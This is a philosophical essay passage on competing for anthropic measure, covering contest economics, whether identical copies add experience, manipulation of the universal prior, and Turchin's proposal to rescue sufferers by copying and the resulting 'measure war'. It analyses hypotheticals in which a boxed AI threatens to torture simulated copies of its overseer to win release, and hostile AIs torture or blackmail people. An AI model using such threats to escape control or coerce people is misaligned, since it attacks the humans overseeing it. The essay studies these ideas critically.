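A small reward is enough if there are many simulations. A billion simulations with a reward of 0.001 each would offset a million copies threatened with a harm of 1 each. Unlike Dr. Evil's vats, this defence adds no new victims. But it does little for someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, as the commenter acknowledged.

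A weakness of the plan is that the simulations will exist only if Dave refuses now and succeeds later. If he expects to do both, he should think he is probably one of the simulations, which gives him a reason to refuse. But if he expects to surrender, he should think that the simulations will never exist and that the only copies are the AI's, which gives him a reason to surrender. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, much like the two stable answers to the Mechanical Blackmail.

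Dave's chance of ever commanding a galaxy is also small. A small chance of an enormous number of simulations can still outweigh a certain million copies if he reasons by SIA, but not if he reasons by SSA with a reference class of only himself and his copies. The AI can make the same kind of promise. Another commenter pointed out that it could commit to torturing Dave's copies later, if it ever escaped by other means, with whatever computing power it had by then. Neither side would have made any copies yet, and Dave would have to judge which was more likely to be able to keep its promise.

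### Number and share

Dr. Evil and the PDF each make brains only to outnumber the other, so every brain one of them makes sets the other back. This is not true of every agent that makes copies.

Suppose two agents each run 100 copies of the same mind, and one of them makes 800 more. The other still has 100 copies, but its share has fallen from 50% (100 of 200) to 10% (100 of 1,000). If it wanted as many happy observer-moments as possible, it has lost nothing, and it has gained if the new copies are happy and it cares about happiness wherever it occurs. If it wanted to control most instances of that mind, it has lost four fifths of its share and needs 800 more copies to get back to 50%.

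Agents that want more copies, rather than a larger share of all copies, can still come into conflict over resources. If two of them use a computer with room for 1,000 copies, each space that one takes is lost to the other. Once the computer is full, an agent's number of copies and its share of the total rise and fall together. But deleting a rival's copies helps an agent that wants a larger share even if the space stays empty, while an agent that wants more copies gains only the freed space.

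An agent who wants to influence what an observer believes about their own situation needs a large share of the observer's copies, because under the indifference principle that share equals the observer's credence that they are under that agent's control. The contest that Turchin calls a measure war is also about share. In such contests, each extra copy has less effect as the totals grow. If two agents have 100 copies each, one more copy raises an agent's share by about a quarter of a percentage point, but at 1,000 each it adds only about a fortieth of a point. If both agents double their copies, their shares stay the same and both have used more resources.

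### What the race costs

Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover them if they lose. In a Tullock contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The same formula applies if rivals divide the prize in proportion to their spending, as they would if the prize were measure and each unit of spending bought the same amount. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) work out how much each rival spends in equilibrium, when no rival can do better by changing only its own spending, in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*.

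Let the prize be worth *V* to each of *n* equal rivals. A rival that spends *x* while the others spend *X* in total gets *V* × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*. Spending one more unit is worth it as long as it brings in more than one unit of the prize, so the rival stops when

*V* × *X* / (*x* + *X*)² = 1

In equilibrium all the rivals spend the same amount, so *X* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Solving for *x* gives *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² for each rival and *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* in total. The table gives the amounts for a prize worth 100.

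| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each one's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize and ten spend 90% of it, although each gets the same equal share it would get if they all spent much less. If two rivals spent 1 each instead of 25, each would still get half the prize, and its net gain would be 49 instead of 25. But neither could rely on the other to spend only 1, because an agent does best against a rival that spends 1 by spending 9, which gets it 90% of the prize and a net gain of 81.

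Rivals waste less when one can make copies more efficiently than the other. If the prize is worth 100 and one of two rivals needs twice as many resources per copy, the equations from Díaz-García and colleagues imply that each spends 22.2, or 44.4 in total. The more efficient rival gets two thirds of the prize. A third rival that needed three times as many resources per copy as the most efficient one would stay out, because it would spend more than it could expect to win. If there are only two rivals and one needs 100 times as many resources per copy, they spend only about 2 in total, and the efficient one gets 99% of the prize. A superintelligent AI that could make copies far more efficiently than anyone else would therefore have little need to race.

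A contest is more wasteful if it favours the bigger spender more than proportionally. One way to represent this is to raise each rival's spending to a power *τ* before working out the shares. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each of *k* equal rivals a net gain of

*V* × (1/*k* − *τ*(*k* − 1)/*k*²)

as long as *τ* is less than *k*/(*k* − 1), and zero otherwise. With two rivals and *τ* = 1, each gains 25, as in the table. At *τ* = 1.5 each gains 12.5, and at *τ* = 2 neither gains anything. Ten rivals gain nothing once *τ* reaches about 1.11.

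The brain race is an extreme case because Dr. Evil cannot partly surrender. Apart from his small head start of *C*/*T* copies, the side with more copies gets everything it wants. Economists call this an all-pay auction, since the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays their bid. Suppose two equal rivals bid for a prize worth 100. If one makes a fixed bid below 100, the other can win by bidding slightly more. If one bids 100, the other does best by bidding nothing, but then the first could have won with a much smaller bid. In equilibrium both sides choose their bids at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so it gains nothing on average, and neither does any other bid in the range. Each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize. *Search Contests* (2026) credits Baye, Kovenock and de Vries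 (1996) with the result that rivals in such auctions use up the whole prize.

Limited budgets change these totals. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) studies two bidders who cannot spend more than they have. If the prize is worth 100 to both and each has a budget of 30, both spend all of it. Each wins half the time and gains 20 on average, and together they spend 60. If one of them has 31 instead, the poorer bidder stays out 70% of the time and spends 4.5 on average, while the richer one spends 25.5 on average and wins about 95% of the time. Average total spending falls to 30, the size of the smaller budget. If both budgets are above 100, the total is 100 again. Close races between equals therefore waste the most, and a small but visible advantage can settle most of the contest with less spending.

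All these figures assume that the rivals have other uses for their resources. Liu and colleagues contrast the all-pay auction with the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide fixed resources among several contests and tend to use everything because they gain nothing by holding any back. Similarly, two AIs that had equal resources and cared only about their share of measure would put all their resources into copying. Each would end up with half, the same share as if both had used only 1%.

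Dr. Evil and the PDF respond to each other in turn. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that a Tullock contest between two rivals has the same outcome whether they move in turn or at once. With more than two, rivals use up more of the prize when they move in turn, and a small number of them is enough to use up almost all of it.

The losses can be even greater if each side can keep responding. Suppose the side with more copies takes a prize worth 100, each copy costs 1, and the PDF leads by 61 copies to 60. Dr. Evil can take the lead by making two more. He can't recover what he has already spent, so he compares a cost of 2 with a prize of 100 and makes them. The PDF then faces the same choice. Together they have already spent more than the prize is worth, but to each side, making a few more copies still looks better than stopping. A side that foresaw this might never start, or might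 try to make so many copies at the outset that a reply would cost more than the prize.

Making each further copy might also take more effort as a rival uses up the matter and energy nearest to it. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers contests with many entrants and many prizes in which cost rises with the square of effort. The fraction of the prizes' value that the entrants use up is then proportional to the value of each prize. In a Tullock contest with constant costs, the fraction doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

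### Do identical copies add anything?

These models assume that rivals who spend more get more of whatever they are competing for. The simplest way to gain measure is to run more copies, but this might fail if the copies are exactly alike. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

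According to Unification, a thousand identical copies of Dr. Evil reading the PDF's message share a single experience. If self-locating belief depends on the number of experiences, the PDF gains nothing by making the other 999. Making the copies slightly different would not help, because they would notice the difference, and the threat works only if they cannot tell themselves apart.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no objection to making the copy. In an infinite universe where every possible brain state already occurs somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist. He thinks we should reject a view with this consequence.

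His other main argument is that Unification removes our usual reason for treating observations as good evidence. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 kelvin by accident or delusion even if the true value is 2.7. We normally trust our own reading because such observers are rare. But on Unification each possible experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it, so accurate readings are no more common than mistaken ones.

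Bostrom adds that if Unification is true, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that some brain in a distant galaxy had already been through. Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found, imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece until they have changed places, and argues that you must have been in both all along. Bostrom replies that this raises a puzzle about which person is which but does not show that there was only one experience.

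His case for Duplication is fairly strong, though it relies on consequences that a committed opponent could accept. The argument from evidence matters more here, since anyone who reasons about how likely they are to be a copy already treats some experiences as more common than others.

If Duplication is true, it is not obvious what counts as a second copy. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone pictures a plane along the middle of each wire, inserts a thin sheet of insulation there, and then pulls the two halves apart, leaving two computers and two streams of experience. Bostrom concludes that the second stream appears when the insulation goes in. Picturing a plane cannot create a second stream, and the halves already work independently before they are pulled apart. Without the insulation, the two halves worked as one computer, because a blockage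 in the upper half of a wire would have sent the current through the lower half.

A rival with thick enough circuits could therefore double its number of copies by adding insulation. Building a backup for every component would not have the same effect. If each logic gate has a twin and their outputs join again at the next step, the machine is still one computer, because a single gate does far too little to support an experience. To add a copy, the duplicated part has to be large enough, and stay separate long enough, to support an experience on its own.

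Cutting costs with unreliable hardware might produce less than a whole copy. Bostrom considers a computer whose gates have only some probability of giving the right output, but which by luck all do so on one run. If the gates were perfectly reliable, there would be one mind, and if their outputs were completely random, there would be none. He sees no sensible place in between for a sharp cut-off, where a tiny change in reliability would create or destroy a whole mind, so he suggests that there could be a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same to the person who had it, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

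### What raises each kind of measure

Adding insulation doubles the number of copies but may not increase other kinds of measure. The table shows how four actions would affect each candidate measure, assuming that Duplication is true.

| Action | Number of copies | Copies weighted by branch | Physical computation | Ease of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run another copy on new hardware | rises by one | rises by the branch's weight | rises | rises, by more if the copy is easy to find |
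| Insulate the halves of a thick computer | doubles | doubles | no change | little change |
| Split into two quantum branches | doubles if each branch counts | no change | no change if weighted by branch | no change |
| Move a copy to an easily described place | no change | no change | no change | doubles for each bit saved |

Quantum branching is the easiest way to multiply copies, but it doesn't raise their total measure, because the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. If a branch of weight 0.1 splits into two branches of weight 0.05, a mind with one copy in each still has a total measure of 0.1. An agent in an unlikely branch can still raise its measure by making more copies within that branch.

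If measure follows physical computation or energy, an agent gains nothing by running more copies on the same hardware. It would do better to run a few minds on thick, wasteful circuits. Rivals would then compete for matter and energy, and the one with the most would win even if its computers were crude.

An agent that does not know which measure is correct has a difficult choice between efficient and inefficient computers. Efficient computers are best if copies count equally and worst if energy is what matters. The agent could divide its resources between the two, but it would waste part of them whichever measure is correct.

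### Competing to be easy to find

Under UDASSA, which gives more measure to observer-moments that are easier to locate, an agent could raise its measure by running copies in many places, so that a program needs fewer bits to locate one of them. If the copies are spread evenly, doubling their number saves about one bit. Putting a single copy somewhere much easier to describe could have the same effect with fewer resources. A location that saves 20 bits raises measure about as much as running a million copies in ordinary places.

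The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a contest of this kind over predictions that depend on the same universal distribution. He restates the idea in a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a post in which Michael Cohen disputes an earlier essay by Christiano. Suppose someone predicts a camera's next reading by considering every program that would have produced the readings so far and giving the shortest ones the most weight. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and some of those universes contain civilizations. If a civilization can work out that somebody elsewhere may be using its universe in this way, it can try to control the program's output and so change the prediction.

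In Christiano's story, the civilization discovers that its physics is equivalent to a very simple Turing machine, with perhaps 22 states. It studies how a program might extract a string of bits from such a universe, then writes its chosen string wherever a short program would be likely to read. It might arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, build a quadrillion cameras, or encode the string in the most energetic events in the universe. The program that was supposed to win has to locate one ordinary camera that nobody designed to be easy to find. Christiano thinks this gives the civilization an enormous advantage.

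The effort need not take many resources, because the civilization could decide at random whether to try at all, with a 1% chance of going ahead. This would reduce its influence by a factor of 100, a reduction of only about 7 bits.

An agent competing for measure under UDASSA could use the same method, with copies of a mind in place of the string. The total measure under the universal distribution is also fixed, because each program has one output. An agent can therefore gain measure only if other patterns lose it, so number and share are no longer separate goals.

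Cohen objects that the civilization cannot know what to aim for. A program writes its output to a tape that nobody inside the simulated universe can see. For every program that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally simple one writes a 0. If 80 output instructions are unknown and each has three possible settings, there are 3⁸⁰ combinations, and nothing inside the universe favours any of them. The inhabitants would have no reason to think that the program reads its output from a huge pattern of stars, however important the pattern looked to them. Cohen argues that intelligence does not help when the evidence is equally consistent with every possibility.

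Christiano replies that the civilization can ignore most of these rules because they would produce gibberish, and it can try to control many of the rest at once. It only has to be easier to find than an ordinary camera, so it does not have to guess exactly right. But he says the civilization never gets feedback about whether its efforts work.

Cohen's objection also applies to copies, because an agent cannot learn from observation which Turing machine defines their measure. A rival could use a lot of resources to move its copies to the centre of a galaxy and never find out whether this had increased their measure. A blackmailer who relied on this kind of measure would also have to convince the victim that the copies were easy to locate, which neither of them could check.

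*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. The argument works only if understanding the universal distribution well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem can be solved by several algorithms, some far more efficient than others. This makes the gap plausible but does not show that one exists for a distribution that nobody can compute exactly.

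If there is a gap, the rivals would have to search for good locations, and searching would itself use resources. *Search Contests* models rivals who compete for a prize by paying for repeated attempts until they get a result good enough to stop at. With two rivals, a prize worth 100 and attempts that cost 1 each, both stop only at a result in the top 2%. Each makes 50 attempts on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. This total is the same however good the typical attempt is. Christiano thinks that civilizations in this position would mostly be competing with one another, and that they would quite probably strike bargains early on to avoid the waste.

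## Rescuing minds by copying, and the war it could start

An agent can also copy people to help them. Turchin proposes this for people whose suffering nobody can stop directly, either because they died long ago or because a hostile AI is torturing them in another part of the multiverse. A hostile AI could use the same method to take people back, so each side would have a reason to create most of every mind's successors.

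### The rescue, step by step

Turchin writes S(*t*) for the observer-moment of someone in agony at time *t*. On the copy-friendly view of identity, that person's next experience can be any observer-moment that remembers S(*t*) as the moment just before it, wherever it occurs. The procedure has five steps:

1. A hostile AI is torturing someone, who is now in the state S(*t*).
2. A benevolent AI that has no contact with the hostile one creates 1,000 observer-moments that remember S(*t*) but in which the agony has stopped or greatly eased.
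3. The hostile AI creates one successor, S(*t* + 1), in which the agony continues. The person in S(*t*) now has 1,001 successors and should expect relief with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. (Turchin prints this as "0.999%", a misprint for 99.9%.)
4. The benevolent AI continues each of its 1,000 successors as a life that gets happier and happier. It may merge some of these lives later to save computing power.
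5. It then does the same for S(*t* + 1), and for every later moment of agony.

The remaining pain fades gradually, so that each moment is similar enough to the last for the same person to continue. Turchin expects relief from pain of ordinary human intensity to be instant.

Unlike indexical blackmail, which fails if the victim does not believe the threat, the rescue does not depend on belief. It is meant to change what the sufferer experiences next, and most of the people it is meant to help would never have heard of it.

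The benevolent AI cannot see who is suffering, so Turchin suggests that it generate minds at random. A quantum device fills a file with random bits, and the AI checks whether the file describes a mind. If every quantum outcome occurs in some branch, every possible mind appears in at least one branch. Many benevolent AIs can divide the work without communicating if each does a random part of it.

Random generation makes the figure of 0.999 harder to justify. Turchin's rule is to multiply the number of copies in a branch by the branch's weight. If specifying a mind takes *K* random bits, that mind appears in branches with a combined weight of 2⁻ᴷ. For 100 bits, this is less than one in 10³⁰, and a human mind would need far more bits. The rescue could still work, because the sufferer may also live in a branch of very low weight, but making 1,000 copies no longer guarantees odds of 1,000 to 1.

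Turchin credits the basic concepts to *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published on April Fools' Day 2018. Alexander imagines superintelligent AIs in different universes that predict one another and agree to merge their values. They cannot act in a universe that none of them controls, but they can simulate a person dying there. If they ran a thousand simulations, most of that person's consciousness would be in simulations the AIs control. Alexander calls this "simulation capture" and takes the idea from Armstrong's boxed AI scenario, in which the AI uses simulated copies of a person as hostages.

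Turchin applies the idea to every moment of agony and also considers opponents who can use it. He argues that rescuing sufferers and resurrecting the dead are the same procedure, since anyone in agony may be dead a moment later.

### Copying the relief instead of the agony

In Turchin's first version, in the forum post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the benevolent AI would copy the suffering moment itself. It would make 1,000 copies of S(*t*), all in agony, and then ease their pain. Anyone in that state could conclude that they were probably already in the benevolent AI's care, but the copying would increase the number of people in agony from one to 1,001.

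Turchin proposed discounting very short pains because anyone can bear a tenth of a second of pain. One commenter replied that a tenth of a second is about a tenth as bad as a full second, and saw no reason to discount it further. Another said the plan seemed no different from torturing people at random.

In the revised version, the AI copies only the next moment. Turchin imagines a woman who is dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, the AI creates 1,000 people who remember being her and learn that they are cured. They all remember her agony, but the AI has not put any of them through it.

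This removes the extra suffering, but it makes the argument rely more on a theory of identity. In the first version, the sufferer doesn't know who they are now, much like Dr. Evil, and 1,000 of the 1,001 people in that state will get relief whichever theory is true. In the revised version, only one person needs to be in the state S(*t*), and they are in the hostile AI's power. They should expect relief only if the 1,000 new people are continuations of them.

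The AI could also create painless successors of S(*t* − 1), the moment before the agony begins. The person would then probably never experience the agony. This helps less for someone in the middle of a long torture, because their previous moments were agony too.

### What has to be true

Turchin lists the assumptions behind the rescue:

1. Everything possible exists.
2. Superintelligent AI is possible, and only two kinds matter here: AIs that want people to suffer and AIs that want to help them.
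3. Hostile AIs are very rare, and everyone involved knows this.
4. Copy-friendly identity is true.
5. Measure depends only on the number of copies, and a digital mind has as much of it as a biological one.
6. The length of suffering matters as well as its intensity, and only unbearable suffering calls for a rescue.
7. Reasoning as if one were a random sample from one's copies is valid.

He defines suffering as unbearable if it is so intense, long and apparently endless that a person would rationally choose suicide.

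Turchin thinks that someone unsure about the philosophy should still give the whole scheme a 10% to 50% chance of working, which he compares favourably with the success rates of many cancer therapies. This seems generous. If the seven assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. At 50% each, it would be less than 1%. The assumptions are not really independent, but several are much disputed.

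He also points out that the danger depends on almost the same assumptions, since without copy-friendly identity, death would be an escape from a hostile AI. This is a good answer to someone who fears such an AI but dismisses the rescue, but it does not help with past suffering. A person who burned to death in a house fire suffered whether or not a copy can continue someone, and if it cannot, no later AI can help them.

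### The anthropic trilemma

If copying can move a person out of agony, it should also be able to move people into other experiences they would prefer. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes how to use copying to win a lottery.

Suppose you are a computer program holding a ticket in a quantum lottery, with a one in a billion chance of winning. You arrange to be paused before the draw. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so they can see that they have won, and then merges them back into one. If you lose, you wake up as a single copy. The winning branch has a weight of one billionth but briefly contains a trillion copies, so its measure is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. The losing branches have a measure of about 1. You should therefore be about 99.9% confident that you will wake up and see that you have won, the same confidence Turchin offers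 the sufferer.

Yudkowsky considers five responses and is not happy with any of them. The simplest is to accept that the trick works and that people can use computing power to choose what they experience. Turchin accepts this and says that his rescue is like winning Yudkowsky's lottery and requires the same "anthropic magic".

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that you should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. By then the trillion winners have merged into one, whose branch still has a weight of one billionth. But everyone who has won after five seconds has still won after fifteen, so the usual rules of probability do not allow both expectations.

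This is a problem for Turchin's plan to merge the rescued lives. If the benevolent AI merges 1,000 of them into one, there is one rescued life for every life still in agony. On Bostrom's view, the sufferer should expect relief in the next moment, but after the merger has only an even chance of being among the rescued. The AI could avoid this by never merging the lives, but it would then have to run all 1,000 in full.

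Another response is to deny that anyone continues from one moment to the next. On this view, there is no sense in which you can expect to wake up tomorrow as yourself rather than as Britney Spears. Nobody could then be rescued, but nobody would have a selfish reason to fear being tortured five seconds from now either. Yudkowsky cannot quite believe this, because he doubts that a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff in the belief that someone else would hit the ground.

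Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that extra copies add no experience. If 1,000 identical successors count as one, the sufferer's chance of relief falls to one half. He doubts that this solves the problem, because the copies could each see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging. The benevolent AI could vary its successors in the same way.

The last response undermines the rescue most. Quantum branching leaves total measure unchanged, and so would merging the branches again. The lottery trick fails under this rule because a trillion quantum copies of the winner would share a measure of one billionth. If copying minds followed a similar rule, all of the sufferer's measure would pass to the successor that the hostile AI makes, and people created in another universe could not take any of it. Yudkowsky does not see how such a rule would apply to computers, where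 the number of processors running a mind can go up or down.

Armstrong tests the trick with bets in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011). He uses an ordinary lottery with odds of a million to one, reasons by SIA, and values the average welfare of his future copies. Before the draw, he would refuse to give up a chocolate bar in return for two if he wins. After the draw, but before he learns the result, he is almost certain that he is one of the trillion winners, so he accepts the same bet. His earlier self would have given something up to prevent this. Someone could exploit the change of mind to take his chocolate, and Armstrong concludes that his intuitions are "terminally wrong". One commenter was less worried and compared the losing bet to one a person might make because of amnesia.

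Armstrong's lottery differs from the rescue because only one result of an ordinary draw ever happens, and making more winners cannot change the chance of winning. If Turchin is right about the multiverse, the successor in agony and the 1,000 rescued ones all exist, and the sufferer only has to divide their expectation among them. Someone can therefore reject Armstrong's version of the trick and still accept the rescue.

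Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, reduce the trilemma to a dilemma in which we either accept that something strange happens or give up consistent probabilities or personal identity. They add that the order of copying can matter. If an AI makes ten copies of you at once, you are equally likely to be any of them. If it makes each copy from the one before, and you follow the path through every split, the last has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being you.

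Turchin relies on this kind of reasoning when he proposes a simpler rescue that creates only one painless successor for each moment of agony. The sufferer has a 1/2 chance of remaining in agony at each step, so the chance of still being in agony after ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. *The I-Less Eye* (2010) had used the same argument to conclude that someone who is copied 99 times has a 0.5⁹⁹ chance of still being the original.

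We could instead count the people who exist after the tenth step. One is still in agony, and ten have escaped, one at each step. Someone who might equally be any of the 11 has a 1 in 11 chance of being in agony, about 93 times higher than 1 in 1,024. Turchin's theory of identity ignores physical origins, which seems to favour this count over one that follows the path through every split. Miller and Turchin think both methods lead to strange results.

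An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether someone who will be tortured in an hour should spend that hour making copies of themselves who won't be tortured. The commenter wanted an answer before adopting an updateless decision theory, which doesn't use expectations about what one will experience. Twelve years later, the commenter knew of no significant progress.

### Does it help anyone?

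Several readers of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, objected that the rescue removes no suffering, because the hostile AI still creates every moment of agony it would have created otherwise. One called the plan "an algorithmic trick without ethical value".

Turchin agrees that a benevolent AI cannot reduce the number of suffering moments, but he says it gives each of them an immediate way out. In his view, total utilitarianism, which adds up all happiness and suffering, leaves out this benefit because it does not account for how long any one person suffers.

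This answer is only partly convincing. After a year, the hostile AI still has a victim who remembers a full year of torture. The rescue only adds other people who remember part of that year and then escaped, so that victims with long memories of torture become a small minority among the successors of the first moment. This may well be a great comfort to someone who faces torture and accepts copy-friendly identity, but it doesn't change the total amount of suffering.

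One commenter could imagine a kind of average utilitarianism that cares about identity favouring the rescue, but found the theory strange. Under such a theory, which averages over one person's successors, adding 1,000 happy ones makes that person's situation much better without easing anyone's pain. A critic of Armstrong's bets pointed out that someone who valued the average could also buy lottery tickets and kill themselves in every branch where they lost. Armstrong replied that this depends on how much the person values a world with no copies of them.

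Another objection is that the benevolent AI could do just as much good by using the same computing power to create 1,000 new, happy people with no memories of torture. Turchin replied that the moment after agony ends would be the happiest of all, like hearing from an angel that one's cancer has gone. His critic answered that an AI could give anyone this feeling by making them believe they had just been saved, without matching them to a real victim.

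Turchin's better reply was that if nothing connects one observer-moment to the next, creating any happy observer-moments dilutes past suffering by making any given moment less likely to be one of agony. He added that if memory does connect them, only successors who remember the victim's agony can help the victim. Critics who think bodies or brains matter to identity can reject both halves of this reply. One said that if they were suffering intensely, it would not comfort them to know that people who had once been just like them were now happy. Turchin called that view of identity reasonable but said it had other consequences.

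The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the victim survives as a copy. If so, the rescue helps the victim in a way that creating happy strangers would not. Otherwise, it uses a lot of resources to create new people who are happy but have terrible memories.

### The measure war

A hostile AI could use the same procedure to take people back from their rescuers, by creating successors of a happy person who are suddenly tortured. Turchin calls this kind of contest a "measure war" in *Message to Any Future AI*, though there a benevolent AI and a rogue one compete to run most copies of the rogue, rather than competing over the successors of people.

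Suppose that at every step hostile agents make *m* successors of each observer-moment and benevolent agents make *n*, whoever controlled that moment before. Then the hostile share after every step is

*m* / (*m* + *n*)

The share does not depend on the number of steps. Someone who has just been rescued has the same chance of torture in the next moment as someone who has not. If the hostile side never recaptures anyone, the chance that a person is still captive after *k* steps is (*m* / (*m* + *n*))ᵏ, because that person must fail to escape every time. Setting *m* and *n* to 1 and *k* to 10 gives Turchin's figure of 1 in 1,024.

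| Hostile and benevolent successors per step | Hostile share after 1 step | After 10 steps, no recapture | After 10 steps, with recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 50% |
| 1 and 9 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 1 and 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.1% |

Turchin mentions this problem himself. He says the rescue effort must be stronger than any attempt to steal people back, and that the benevolent side could regain a stolen person almost at once.

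Suppose each step lasts one second. With 1,000 benevolent successors for every hostile one, a person would fall into hostile hands about once every 17 minutes, usually escape after a second, and spend about 86 seconds of each day in agony. With a million benevolent successors for every hostile one, this would happen to them about once every 12 days.

Turchin suggests that even extreme pain might be bearable for two seconds, which would make the second case tolerable. But the benevolent side would have to keep its advantage for as long as the hostile side kept fighting. It would also have to run the successors of everyone it had already saved. If each observer-moment had 1,001 successors and all of them led different lives, there would be about 10³⁰ lives after ten steps.

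Even rare recapture keeps the hostile side's share from falling to zero. For example, if half the people in hostile hands escape at each step, and the hostile side recaptures one in 1,000 of those who are free, its share settles at about 0.2%, or twice Turchin's 1 in 1,024.

### Aiming at one mind

The benevolent side also has to protect everyone, because it does not know whom the hostile side will attack. Turchin concedes that a hostile AI could probably succeed if it used all the resources of one observable universe to torture a single person chosen at random.

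Suppose that the benevolent side has 1,000,000 units of computing power, the hostile AI has one, and each unit produces the same amount of measure. If the benevolent side spreads its units evenly over a billion minds, each mind gets 0.001 units. The hostile AI can then put its whole unit into one mind and have 1,000 times as much measure there as the benevolent side. That person should expect agony with probability 0.999, even though the benevolent side has a million times more computing power. To reverse those odds for every mind, the benevolent side would need 1,000 units for each, or a trillion in total.

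Turchin's rescuers would actually be in a worse position, because they have to protect every possible mind, and there are far more than a billion.

However, the hostile AI gains less measure by aiming at one mind than by spreading out. If it divided its unit among all the minds, it would hold about a millionth of the measure of each, which adds up to the measure of 1,000 minds. By aiming at one, it gets slightly less than the measure of one mind, but it can hold that mind almost continuously. Turchin assumes that long suffering is much worse than the same amount in brief flashes, so on his view aiming at one mind is the more serious threat.

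Turchin replies that hostile AIs in different branches could not secretly agree on a victim, because they can coordinate only by predicting one another, and the benevolent AIs can make the same predictions. This lack of secrecy helps only if each mind's defence is too strong for a single attacker. In the example, one hostile AI wins without allies. If each mind had 1,000 units of defence, a lone attacker would get only a 1 in 1,001 share, and 1,000 attackers would have to choose the same target to reach one half.

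A stronger reply follows from Turchin's rule about branches. A hostile AI that chose its victim with a quantum device would choose a different person in each branch. Each of the billion minds would be the target in branches with a billionth of the total weight, so the attack would be spread over all of them, and the hostile share of each mind would fall back to about a millionth. If the AI instead chose by a fixed calculation, the benevolent side might be able to repeat the calculation and defend the right person. To succeed, the AI needs a target that is the same in nearly every branch and that nobody can predict, which may be possible but is harder than picking a name at random.

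### Why Turchin expects the rescuers to win

Turchin gives two main reasons for thinking that hostile AIs could not win the war, and says that either would be enough. The first is that they may be unable to cooperate, perhaps because they are evil for different reasons. This reason is weak, because hostile AIs that have never heard of one another still add to *m* whenever they torture the same person. Cooperation would only help them avoid duplicating work and choose targets.

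The other reason is that hostile AIs have, in total, millions of times less measure than the benevolent AIs that work together. If so, the hostile share is tiny, at least when both sides spread their efforts. Turchin assumes that all AIs end up with similar resources, because the observable universe is limited in size, so the side with more universes wins. He expects few hostile AIs because they would arise only from unlikely mistakes, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign in the goals of an AI meant to be kind. He also assumes that people can work out how to build a benevolent AI, and do so in far more worlds than produce a hostile one. He does not count worlds in which an AI kills everyone painlessly.

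Hostile AIs can arise from strategy as well as from mistakes. Turchin notes that an AI with quite different goals, such as making paperclips, might torture people to win concessions from a benevolent AI. *Message to Any Future AI* adds that this makes sense only if there is a benevolent AI to blackmail. Rescuers who would give up a great deal to protect people could therefore increase the number of AIs that threaten people. Turchin thinks such blackmail is less likely to work between AIs that have no contact, but he gives little argument for this.

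Turchin also argues that hostile AIs probably do not control most observers, because most people are not in agony now. If 99% of observers were in agony, a randomly chosen one would have a 1% chance of being free of it. The chance would be 50% if half were in agony, and nearly 100% if one in a million were. Finding oneself free of agony therefore favors the one-in-a-million case over the 99% case by about 100 to 1, but over the 50% case by only 2 to 1. This observation cannot show that the hostile share is as small as one in a million. Turchin says only that it rules out 99%, and perhaps 50%, and admits that the usual objections to such anthropic arguments apply.

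Another reason, from *Message to Any Future AI*, is that the benevolent side cares more about the outcome. Human well-being is a benevolent AI's main goal, so it would use an astronomical amount of resources to win. A rogue AI that only wants human atoms would lose perhaps a millionth of its resources by leaving people alone, so it would rather give way than fight. This argument is reasonable if the rogue AI is indifferent to people, but it fails if the AI's goal is to make them suffer, because it then has as much at stake as its opponents.

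Turchin's confidence therefore depends almost entirely on hostile AIs being rare, and he has no measurement of how rare they are. He lists defeat as one thing that could go wrong. *Quantum immortality and AI risk* (2025) still lists resurrection by a friendly AI in a disconnected part of the universe as a possible fate for someone who survives an AI catastrophe, but it also lists torture.

### What the war would use up

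The rescue takes a lot of computation even without an enemy. In the basic version, a benevolent AI runs 1,000 full lives for every moment of agony. If a moment lasts one second, an hour of agony requires 3.6 million lives. Turchin suggests that the AI could reduce the load by ignoring bearable pain, rescuing people only once every two seconds, and making one successor each time instead of 1,000. The same hour would then require 1,800 lives, but with so few successors a hostile AI could easily take people back.

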